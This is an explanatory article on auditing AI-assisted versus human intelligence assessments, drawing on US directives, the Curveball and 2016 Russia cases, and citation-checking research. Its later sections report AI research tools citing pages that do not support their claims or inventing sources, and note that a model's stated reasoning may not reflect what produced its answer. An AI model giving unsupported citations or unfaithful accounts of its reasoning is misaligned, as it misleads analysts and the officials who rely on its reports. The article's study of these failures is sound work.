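# Can AI-assisted intelligence analysis be audited better than human analysis?

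## What an audit of an intelligence assessment must answer

Intelligence analysis turns secret and public information about foreign states, armed groups and events into judgments a government can act on. Its main product is the finished assessment, the document that gives an intelligence service's judgment to a decision-maker. In an audit, someone other than the author later examines how the service reached that judgment and whether the evidence supports it. Services now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of the work, from searching files to drafting text. Some practitioners expect this to make audits easier, because software can record each step. Others expect it to make audits harder, because nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model arrives at its output.

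### From raw reports to a finished assessment

Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's cabinet meetings, and military planners cannot inspect an enemy's missiles. *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, therefore describes intelligence as a kind of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe for them and interpret what it finds. The service's officers recruit informants, photograph sites from satellites and intercept communications. A single raw report from this work often contains little more than what one person said or one sensor picked up.

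Raw reports become a finished assessment through search, filtering, translation, extraction of names and dates, summary, and drafting. These steps make up the pipeline, whether people or machines carry them out. Managers and colleagues then revise the draft and approve it. Material drops out at every stage, and the reader sees only what remains.

The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* requires the director to ensure that national intelligence reaches the president, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress. Few of these readers have time to read the underlying reports.

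Someone may need to retrace the work behind an assessment for several reasons. Events may contradict the judgment, or two agencies may disagree and want to know why. A service may learn that an informant lied, and must then find every assessment that relied on that person. Some reviews are routine. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* provides for regular, detailed reviews of finished products under an official who had no direct part in producing any of them. The Director of National Intelligence briefs the congressional intelligence committees on the findings each year.

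In an invented example, an assessment says that a foreign state is "likely" (55–80%) to move missiles within ten days. The agency held 2,000 possibly relevant reports. A search narrowed them to 40, and the assessment cites 12. Three of the 12 come from one human source, an army officer who talked to the agency's case officer, an allied service and a diplomat. Each of them wrote a report, the three reports name different originators, and nobody noticed that they shared a source. This is circular reporting, in which reports that seem independent come from one original source.

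Such a mistake can change the answer. Suppose the chance of a move, based on the other nine cited reports, is one in five, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a report like the officer's is twice as probable if the state is preparing a move as if it is not. Three independent reports then multiply the odds by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, giving 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. One source heard three times multiplies them by only 2, giving 2 to 4, or 33%. On their standard scale, American analysts would call 67% "likely" and 33% "unlikely".

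### Why an auditable assessment may still be wrong

An assessment is auditable if an outsider can reconstruct how its authors made it and check each part. It is accurate if its judgments turn out to be correct. An assessment can have either quality without the other.

On September 19, 1962, the United States Intelligence Board issued an estimate, a finished assessment on behalf of several agencies, which judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic offensive weapons in Cuba. Within weeks, American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles there. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, Kent (1964) reviewed the reasoning and defended it. Sherman Kent had run the board that drafted the estimate, so his review falls short of an audit. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, comes nearer to one. Forty-five years after the estimate, Smith could still examine its argument, compare it with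 Kent's defense, and conclude that knowing about mental traps had not been enough to avoid them.

Suppose instead that the analyst in the missile example had ignored the reports and written "likely" on a hunch, and the missiles had moved on the sixth day. The judgment would look good, but an auditor would find nothing in it to examine and no reason to trust the analyst's next judgment.

A single outcome also cannot settle whether a probabilistic judgment was sound. If analysts use "likely" correctly, between 20 and 45 of every 100 events they call likely will not happen. Whether the missiles have moved by day ten therefore doesn't show whether the analyst worked carefully, so an auditor has to examine how the analyst reached the judgment.

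### The American standards for a good record

The most developed public rules for such a record come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence community. The rules followed two failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after the Iraq error, found that analysts struggled to state their assumptions up front, explain their logic and identify what they did not know. It added that earlier inquiries, as far back as 1976, had met many of the same obstacles.

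Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), lists nine standards of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its working methods. Four are most directly relevant to an audit.

Analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources. Relevant factors include a source's access to the information, its possible motives and bias, how old the information is and whether an adversary may have planted it.

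They should also express uncertainty in fixed terms, using a seven-band scale that runs from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and it forbids putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could hold with low confidence that a missile move is likely, if the evidence pointed that way but was thin.

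Another standard is that analysts distinguish intelligence from assumptions and judgments. A linchpin assumption is one that must be true for a judgment to hold. In the missile example, it might be that fuel trucks near the base are there to support a move rather than a routine exercise. Analysts should state such an assumption openly, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name signs that would change the judgment.

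Finally, they should identify and assess plausible alternatives, such as the routine exercise or a bluff in which the state wants foreign satellites to see preparations.

One of the directive's nine standards covers accuracy. Under it, analysts should make the most accurate judgment possible with the information available, and should not avoid a hard judgment to reduce the risk of being wrong. The directive calls for this in addition to requiring analysts to show their work.

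Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote must include an identifier that lets a reader find the document, and it should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. Citing the original source helps guard against circular reporting, but only if the analyst can see where a report began. The directive also strongly encourages a summary statement on the whole source base, covering its strengths and weaknesses, which sources matter most to the key judgments, and which corroborate or contradict one another. To write that statement in the missile example, a careful author would have had to ask whether the three reports really corroborated each other.

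The rules apply only to the types of product that agencies designate, and they do not require a full record of the search. Sourcing information should avoid "exhaustive source listings", and analysts may not add supplementary references solely to show how widely they searched. In the missile example, the 12 cited reports get endnotes, but the 28 that passed the search and were not cited, and the 1,960 that the search excluded, need not appear anywhere. Agencies may keep more under their own rules. For sources that might vanish, such as a web posting or a telephone call, the directive requires retention for at least one year. For products whose judgments hold for a stated period, agencies must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. An auditor who starts late may find the endnote but not the source.

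### The five audit questions

Taken together, the directives and the statute on reviews lead to five questions. The standards answer some of them better than others.

1. **Which sources were available, and which did the author use?** Under Directive 203, all relevant available information should inform the analysis, and reviewers under the statute check whether it did. Endnotes identify the 12 reports behind the missile judgment. To learn what the other 1,988 contained, and why they dropped out, an auditor needs the search terms and the results.

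2. **Do the sources support the claims?** A reader who opens a cited report should be able to see why it is relevant, according to Directive 206, or else the text must explain. The auditor reads the 12 reports against the sentences that cite them, and also checks whether they are as independent as the text implies.

3. **Can someone repeat the steps?** The directives go part of the way, by asking for a description of methods and for identifiers that make the sources retrievable. Repetition takes more than that. An auditor would want to run the same search on the same 2,000 reports and see whether the same 40 come back.

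4. **What moved the judgment?** The rules on linchpin assumptions, on alternatives and on the most important sources all aim at this. Even a correct endnote cannot settle it, since an author can reach a conclusion first and attach supporting reports afterward.

5. **Who decided, and who approved?** The statute keeps those who produce assessments from running the reviews, and nobody can verify that separation without knowing who took part. Yet neither directive obliges an agency to record in the document which manager changed "roughly even chance" to "likely".

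### How far AI is already in use

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dated the report to 2025, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said a machine produced it without human involvement. Neither outlet reported the report's subject or what record the CIA kept of how the system produced it, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the five questions the agency could answer.

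Ellis said that within two years all of the CIA's analytic platforms would contain AI "coworkers", which would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Ellis also said that the assistants would not do the analysts' thinking, according to Defense One. But a machine's first draft may shape the key judgments even if an analyst edits every line, and the origin of those judgments is what an auditor most wants to know. The agency does not intend to wait for certainty on such points. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said in mid-2026 that there is no risk-free approach to emerging technology.

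The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery and other data about places, was circulating machine-made products by June 2025. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that the agency labeled each one "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product or both, and that software fills it in. Whitworth wanted readers up to the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. The label helps establish whether a person or a machine carried out a step, but it does not by itself let anyone check whether the machine read the image correctly. In May 2026 Whitworth's successor announced a plan to make NGA an "AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint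 coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026).

Sourcing rules have begun to cover AI. Federal News Network reported that a standard ODNI signed on December 2, 2024 sets out how officers cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI services. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list of the rules, shows a separate directive on AI, number 505, dated January 17, 2025. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion article of May 2026, argues that the analytic standards themselves still need to cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts people gave it and the reasons for choosing one model over another. A citation can't supply these details. An auditor can learn from an endnote that an analyst used an AI service, but still has to find out what material the service received.

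### Two rival claims

The case for AI begins with how little human analysts write down. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team, argues that a finished assessment leaves out the most useful parts of the analysis: the hypotheses the analyst entertained, the biases they weighed and the contingencies they compared. Between publications, much of this exists only in someone's head. Software can keep it in a log, a time-stamped record of the inputs, outputs, settings and human actions at each step of a pipeline. Software can also preserve provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and everything that people or programs have done to it since.

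With a good log of the missile assessment, an auditor could see the exact query, list the 1,960 reports it excluded and open the one that ranked forty-first. The auditor could repeat the search with different terms, or trace the three reports back to the army officer if the provenance records reached that far. None of this would require an analyst to remember the work, still be at the agency or be willing to admit a mistake. The practitioners propose to record human judgments in this way as analysts form them. They say the method makes accuracy measurable and errors traceable but does not in itself make analysts more accurate, and that they have yet to demonstrate it over a long track record.

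The case against AI-assisted analysis being easier to audit starts with the difficulty of finding out why a model reached its conclusion. A learned model is a program whose behavior comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A log can preserve every word that went into the model and every word that came out, but the model produces its output by calculating over billions of numbers, and an auditor could store them all without finding a reason among them. If a human analyst gave little weight to a report, the auditor can ask why. The analyst may recall that the source had been wrong before, and the auditor can press for details, compare the answer with what colleagues remember and hold a named person responsible. A model will also give a fluent answer, but that answer is another output, and its fluency is no evidence of faithfulness, the degree to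 which stated reasoning reports what really produced the conclusion. Secrecy makes auditing harder still when the model is used inside an agency that outsiders cannot inspect, a combination the legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls a "double black box".

The Cipher Brief article accepts this objection. Its practitioners leave judgment to human analysts because a model's account of its own reasoning doesn't reliably show why it reached a conclusion. Both claims can be true of the same pipeline, since a log helps most with checking sources, repeating steps and confirming approvals, while opacity mostly makes it harder to find out what moved the judgment. How much harder depends on the model's job. If a model only ranks reports, people can read the ones it ranked low and disagree, but if it drafts the judgment that something is "likely", the auditor also has to recover the model's reasons. The objection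 favors human analysis only to the extent that analysts, questioned months later, can accurately explain what changed their minds.

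## What human analysts leave on the record

The pre-war assessments of Iraq's weapons show how much an auditor can recover from human analysis when access is unusually good. Two American inquiries and a British one studied them, and could read secret files and interview many of the participants. The main document, a National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and said that it had "transportable facilities" for making them. Secretary of State Colin Powell described these mobile laboratories to the United Nations Security Council on February 5, 2003. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had built such laboratories or tried to.

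### One source behind "multiple sources"

The claim depended mainly on an Iraqi engineer whom American agencies called Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him, refused the Americans regular access to him and passed reports of the interviews to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which distributed them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, translators translated his words into a western European language, and DIA officers translated the reports back into English. A CIA analyst told the committee that this caused some misunderstandings.

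The estimate attributed the mobile facilities to several sources. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on the subject, and two other people had supplied one each. A fourth source, an exile linked to an opposition group called the Iraqi National Congress, had also supplied one, but DIA had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, five months before the estimate. The estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the intelligence community deemed "credible". This apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it to mean that he was reliable.

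An auditor checking whether the sources supported the claim would have found that Curveball did describe mobile laboratories. The weakness was in the number of independent sources and the meaning of one adjective. The WMD Commission found that analysts at the time often could not tell from the CIA reports themselves whether a series came from one person or several. The agencies also had no system for tracking which finished products relied on which source, so they could not easily find every paper that a bad source had affected.

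DIA issued a notice that the exile was a fabricator but did not attach it to his report, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognize that the report was his. By July 2002 his information was back in finished assessments, and it later appeared in the estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech but did not realize that the information under discussion came from the same man.

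In 2004, the official British inquiry found that the staff who wrote the assessments also did not fully know key informants' backgrounds and access to information. It found that the public dossier officials made from the assessments left out warnings that the evidence was thin.

### Doubts that stayed out of the text

Some officials had doubted Curveball for more than two years before the estimate. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him, the only American official to do so before the war. The officer noticed that Curveball seemed hungover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had given his lack of English as a reason for refusing meetings. In early 2001 the handling service reported that he was "out of control". Satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. In April 2002 a second foreign service told the CIA that it was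 inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators.

The CIA's biological weapons analysts knew about these problems. They dismissed the wall, speculating that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to fool satellites, and kept relying on the technical detail in his reports. Analysts at other agencies did not see all of the warnings, and readers of the estimate did not learn about any of them.

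An auditor can establish most of this from messages and reports. The record becomes much weaker for the months after the estimate, when the CIA's operations officers tried to warn their superiors. The head of the division that dealt with the handling service said that one of its representatives had told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. On December 19, 2002, one of the division's officers and a weapons analyst argued about him at a meeting, and both remembered a heated exchange. The WMD Commission then had to reconcile the following accounts:

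| Event | What the participants remembered | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting on December 18, 2002, about using Curveball's information in public | The deputy director's assistant did not specifically recall it | A follow-up e-mail shows that it took place and what it was about |
| Conversation before Powell's speech between the division chief and the deputy director, John McLaughlin | The chief remembered warning that Curveball could be a fabricator; McLaughlin remembered no such conversation | McLaughlin said his calendar showed no meeting; two colleagues remembered the chief telling them about one |
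| Telephone call between the division chief and the director, George Tenet, the night before the speech | The chief remembered saying that the reporting had problems; Tenet said that Curveball did not come up | Both men agreed that they had spoken |

The commission could not establish exactly how or why the doubts failed to reach Powell. It noticed that criticism of Curveball became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. The written record was therefore weakest on the most important point, how strongly officers doubted him. In one e-mail a CIA official wrote that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone gave that warning.

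Even a document written at the time can mislead. The day after the December 19 meeting, McLaughlin's assistant summarized the case for Curveball and wrote that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert, later investigated this claim and concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings and that nobody appeared to have built even a mock-up (Aftergood 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*). An auditor who trusted the memo because of its date would have wrongly counted the replication as evidence for Curveball.

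### What the interviews added, and what they cost

Only interviews could show how far Curveball's reports had influenced other judgments. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that without Curveball, analysts could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy suitable parts. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the WMD Commission that the chemical analysts had gradually been coming to think Iraq had little of a chemical weapons program, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them the other way. They reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Nobody reading the chemical section of the estimate could have known that its confidence depended partly on Curveball, an engineer who had described biological laboratories.

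Analysts also said that the approaching war had led them to assume the worst, because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had. This linchpin assumption did not appear in the estimate. These admissions are the best evidence in either inquiry of what influenced the judgment, but the analysts made them after the war, when they knew they had been wrong and had had months to think about why.

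Obtaining such answers took a lot of work. The committee's staff started with about 15,000 pages, made almost 100 further requests that brought in more than 30,000 additional pages, and interviewed over 200 people over a year. The White House refused to provide the president's daily briefs. The director of central intelligence refused to hand over draft revisions of the estimate's biological section, so the staff could not compare versions to see who had changed what.

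The staff, many of them former analysts, also reread the original intelligence, trying to ignore what searchers had since found in Iraq. They concluded that it did not support the judgment that every key part of a biological weapons program was active. This is about as close as human analysis comes to a rerun. Their review showed that careful readers could reach a different conclusion from the same material, but not whether the original analysts would have reached their original conclusion again.

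An auditor cannot simply take an expert's word for what a source said. In December 2003 the DIA officer primarily responsible for Curveball's reports told the committee that Curveball had never claimed to work on a project that produced biological agents, which contradicted the main basis of the estimate. DIA withdrew the statement several weeks later, and the officer explained that he had misread some of the reports in his haste. The committee could catch the mistake because it had the reports.

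### The CIA's review of the Russia assessment

A more recent audit covers an assessment that left a better record. On December 30, 2016, American agencies completed a classified assessment of Russian interference in that year's presidential election, and published a shorter version in January 2017. The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) concentrates on the assessment's most disputed judgment, that Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. CIA director John Ratcliffe ordered the review. According to the CIA (2025), career professionals with decades of experience carried it out. They worked from material the agency had already given to congressional investigators and did not coordinate their findings with other agencies.

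The reviewers used e-mails, drafts and meeting dates to reconstruct the work almost day by day. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to formally agree on it with colleagues in other agencies. The assessment drew on 173 intelligence reports and cited open sources 74 times, and the reviewers considered much of its tradecraft strong. But the "aspired" judgment relied chiefly on one highly classified CIA report, which most of the other participants first saw at the only coordination meeting, on December 19.

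The CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgment, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. The reviewers sided with the NSA because the assessment's own definition of high confidence called for good information from multiple sources. They also found that the authors had cited part of one report but left out a part that conflicted with the "aspired" judgment. That passage, along with a few credible reports that the authors did not cite, suggested that Putin cared less about who won. Checking the citations alone would not have revealed these omissions, so the reviewers had to read the parts of the files that the authors had not used.

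The reviewers could not remove the ambiguity in the main report. A senior operations officer said of one clause that "five people read it five ways". The reviewers checked the raw intelligence and found that the report reproduced the clause accurately and that the analysts had chosen the reading that best fitted the raw material. But they had no way to establish what the original speaker or writer had meant. They called the overall assessment "defensible", which describes the quality of its argument and does not establish what Putin wanted.

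The reviewers also criticized the use of the Steele dossier, a set of unverified reports about Trump and Russia compiled by a former British intelligence officer. Agency heads placed a summary in an annex, with a disclaimer that it had not contributed to the conclusions, but the main text cited the annex as the fourth item supporting the "aspired" judgment. In terms of the audit questions, the agency heads had presented an unused source as a used one. House Intelligence Committee Democrats cite the review to support their position that the dossier played no role in the conclusions. The dates support that position as far as the authors are concerned, because the "aspired" judgment was already in the draft discussed on December 19 and the authors first learned of the dossier on December 20.

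Dates were less helpful for judging whether the drafters had been pressured. Shortly before the coordination meeting, then CIA director John Brennan told the agency's staff that he and two other agency heads strongly agreed about Russia's intentions. The drafters consistently said that nobody had pressed them toward a conclusion, but the reviewers thought the agency heads' involvement had probably influenced participants. Both may be right, since people can adjust to a superior's view without noticing, and nobody can repeat the drafting without Brennan to see whether the text would change.

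The CIA would normally have reviewed such a prominent assessment soon after publication, but officers told the reviewers that the subject had been too politically sensitive. Because of the delay, the reviewers had to ask about events more than eight years old. Politics also affected how the findings reached the public. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the review found no reason to retract the "aspired" judgment, and that Ratcliffe left this out when he released the review and accused Obama-era officials of manipulating intelligence. The reviewers reported a conclusion their director did not advertise, which is some reason to trust their criticisms of the assessment. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, points out how much of the audit concerned a single sentence.

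### Whether reviewers agree with one another

The Russia reviewers measured the assessment against Directive 203, which sets the American standards for analysis. Such a verdict means little if another reviewer would have reached a different one from the same document. Consistency between reviewers matters when an agency withdraws finished work, as the CIA did with 19 products in 2026.

In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested how consistently people apply the standards. They recruited 15 graduate students and graduates in the humanities, most with experience marking essays, and gave them two hours of training. The raters practiced on sample reports and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to read the criteria. Each then scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems over four working days, using a detailed rating guide based on eight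 of the nine standards.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1 and indicates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between reports rather than from differences between raters or chance. By convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent. Reliability was poor for single raters, despite their training, but good to excellent for scores averaged across groups of raters. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters for each product.

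Averaging explains the improvement, because one rater's harshness and another's leniency partly cancel out if they score independently. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With an illustrative *r* of 0.35, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.62, and the average of fifteen has a reliability of 0.89.

These raters were not intelligence officers, and professionals might agree more often. The test was also easier than real work, because each problem came with all the information needed to solve it. A reviewer of a real assessment may have to judge whether the author overlooked a report in a file that the reviewer has never opened. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since reviewers can share the same mistaken idea of good reasoning. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) describes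 a dispute over whether the standards do much to improve analysis, though it adds that supporters and many critics consider them better than what came before. Scoring would still be inconsistent if the same reviewers graded a machine's draft.

### How well people know their own reasons

Questioning an analyst helps most with the fourth audit question, what moved the judgment, but only if the analyst knows the answer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do not. In one experiment, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

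Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than identifying the cause through introspection. In several of their studies, outsiders who had only heard a description of the situation guessed the same causes that participants reported.

In later experiments on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it, but on some trials used sleight of hand to substitute the rejected face. Participants missed about three-quarters of the switches. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had.

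This may well not fully apply to intelligence analysts. Choosing between faces takes seconds and has no consequences, whereas an analyst may spend weeks on a judgment, write several drafts and defend it to colleagues. That process makes many of the reasons explicit. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know a good deal about what they attended to and what they intended. An analyst who says "I checked the satellite images before I read the officer's report" is recalling an action, which an auditor can check against access records. A claim about how much the images influenced the judgment is much more like the claims the shoppers got wrong.

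Research on experts suggests that training does not remove the problem. In 1972 Paul Slovic and colleagues asked stockbrokers to rate shares using several pieces of financial information and to say how much importance they gave each piece. Their answers poorly matched the importance implied by their ratings, and the more experienced brokers had less insight into their own method. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, drew on research of this kind in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to argue that experienced analysts tend to overestimate how many factors they weigh, when a few factors dominate their judgments.

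The Curveball case is consistent with this, though it is not an experiment. The CIA's lead analyst defended Curveball's reports as detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had put too much weight on the reports because they matched what the analysts already believed. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence much the same about the profession, calling the appeal of a mobile program "kind of like a built-in bias". That analyst saw the bias in specialists as a group, after the war. The lead analyst would have been less likely to name it in December 2002 as a reason for trusting Curveball.

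### What questioning can still recover

Skilled questioning can improve a person's account. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment but guided some participants through a detailed description of how they had chosen before asking them to justify the choice. These participants detected the switch in 80% of cases. An auditor can use a similar method by interviewing analysts early and asking what they read and did, in order, before asking for their reasons. A model's stated reasoning may also fail to reflect how it reached its answer, but addressing that requires different methods.

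An analyst's colleagues also read drafts, attend meetings and remember objections, and an auditor can question them separately. Two people remembered the division chief saying that he had warned McLaughlin. Their memories do not prove that he did, but they make it harder to believe that he invented the warning after the war. Interviews can also uncover facts that nobody thought to record. The chief said, for example, that a foreign officer called Curveball crazy over lunch, where no system would have logged the remark.

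But witnesses can have reasons to stay quiet. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reported that CIA analysts who argued after the war that the agency should admit it had been duped were forced out of their jobs. Auditors depend on people like these to speak openly, and colleagues who saw them forced out had reason to say less.

### Structured techniques and why analysts skip them

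Because memory is faulty, it is safest for analysts to write down their reasons as they work. Structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods that intelligence services teach, require this to varying degrees. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the assumptions their conclusions depend on, then note how sure they are of each one and what would undermine it. In a devil's advocacy exercise, someone writes the best case against the prevailing view. Both produce a document that an auditor can compare with the finished text.

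Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses leaves the most detailed record. The analyst draws a grid with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, and marks in each cell whether the item fits the explanation. The favored explanation is the one with the least evidence against it. In the missile example from the previous section, the columns would be a real move, a routine exercise and a bluff. Fuel trucks near the base fit all three, so they don't help the analyst choose between them, however alarming they look. If the army officer's three reports take up three rows, an auditor can merge them and see whether the favored explanation changes.

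The grid records the analyst's marks but not the reasons for them. An analyst who believed Iraq was hiding its laboratories could have marked the wall as consistent with Curveball's story, since deception would account for it. That entry would still have been useful, because a reviewer could have spotted it and asked what evidence there was that the wall was temporary.

Analysts often skip these steps because they take time. The Russia assessment explored no alternative scenarios, even though the NSA had raised the possibility of another judgment, and the CIA reviewers blamed this partly on the deadline. The WMD Commission found that demand for current reporting crowded out longer research and that agencies rewarded analysts for the number of pieces they finished. Under those incentives, analysts can easily skip filling in a grid that no reader will see. A completed grid can also embarrass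 them later, because it records the doubts they overruled.

Training and instruction do not guarantee a complete record either. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a test problem and randomly assigned some of them to use Heuer's technique. Those assigned to use it did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that it reduced their bias was mixed. An auditor who finds a grid in the file still has to ask which steps the analyst left out, and whether the analyst filled in the grid before or after reaching the judgment.

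## Checking sources and citations

Reviewers of the Iraq and Russia assessments spent much of their time comparing cited reports with the sentences that cited them. Software can do much of this work for every sentence in a draft, provided the pipeline keeps the right material. The results help answer the first two audit questions: which sources the author had and used, and whether those sources support the claims.

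### Linking each claim to a passage

Many AI research tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program fetches documents from a store and a large language model drafts an answer from them. TNW (2025), a US government technology journal, published an article on adapting this method to intelligence analysis. According to The Cipher Brief, the CIA already uses language models on a platform called OSIRIS to summarize open-source material. Because software passes the documents to the drafting model, the system can store exactly what the model received.

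In the missile example, the pipeline should store the search query, the 40 reports it returned as they were worded that day, their ranks, and the identifiers of the 1,960 reports it excluded. An auditor who has only the 12 cited reports cannot tell whether the report ranked twenty-third contradicted them.

A stored set also exposes invented sources, which language models sometimes produce. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the web addresses cited in AI-written reports with each system's log of retrieved pages, and discarded any citation missing from the log. They also took the page text from the log instead of downloading it again, since pages change and some are behind paywalls.

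Next, software splits the draft into claims, which are often smaller than sentences. "Fuel trucks reached the base on Monday and officers have canceled their leave, so a move within ten days is likely" contains two facts and a judgment. A report can support either fact, but the judgment is the author's inference, so the pipeline should label it as one and list the facts behind it.

Splitting involves some guesswork. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that assumes a citation at the end of a passage covers all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often intend this, but the rule also assigns a source to sentences whose writer had no source.

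The pipeline then links each claim to a passage of a few lines, since a link to a forty-page document leaves most of the checking to the reader. A second language model, the checker, judges whether the passage supports the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, uses a strict version of this test. Its checker rates each claim as supported, partly supported or contradicted, or rates the material as insufficient. A source that covers only one part of a claim counts as partial support. The checker must preserve every date, condition and qualification, may not fill in missing premises, and may not use a better source to make up for a bad citation. If the army officer said that the missiles would move "if the order comes" and the draft drops the condition, the claim should fail.

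Claims of absence do not fit this scheme well because no single passage supports them. "There is no sign of activity at the northern depot," for example, may depend on 40 reports that never mention the depot. *GANDR* (2026), which describes a claim checker for legal answers, lists such claims as a problem that its verdicts do not yet handle. An auditor can test a claim of absence only against the stored record of the search, which is another reason to keep sources the draft did not cite.

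In longer pipelines the drafting model may never see the original documents. One program summarizes them, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report from the notes. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tested each program's output against that program's own inputs, in this order:

1. The checker collects every span of the input that supports the sentence. If the spans together do not support it fully, the sentence is a hallucination, a statement with no adequate basis in the material.
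2. It removes the spans that carry no citation and tests again. A failure here means that the sentence relied on unsourced material.
3. It keeps only the spans whose citations also appear with the sentence and tests a third time. A failure now means that the sentence has lost a source it needed.

Programs that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled outputs. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a program that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sampled sentences. When the researchers replaced the notes given to AI-Q's final writer with raw extracts from the documents, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Under Directive 206, analysts should already cite the most original usable source, and this result is a practical reason to hold an AI pipeline to the same rule.

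### Error rates in AI research tools

Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. The researchers then scored each citation on whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Results for five of the models follow.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
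|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few of these links will nearly always find a working page on the right subject, and may not check further. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still mostly worked and led to relevant pages. The developers have since released newer models, whose rates may differ.

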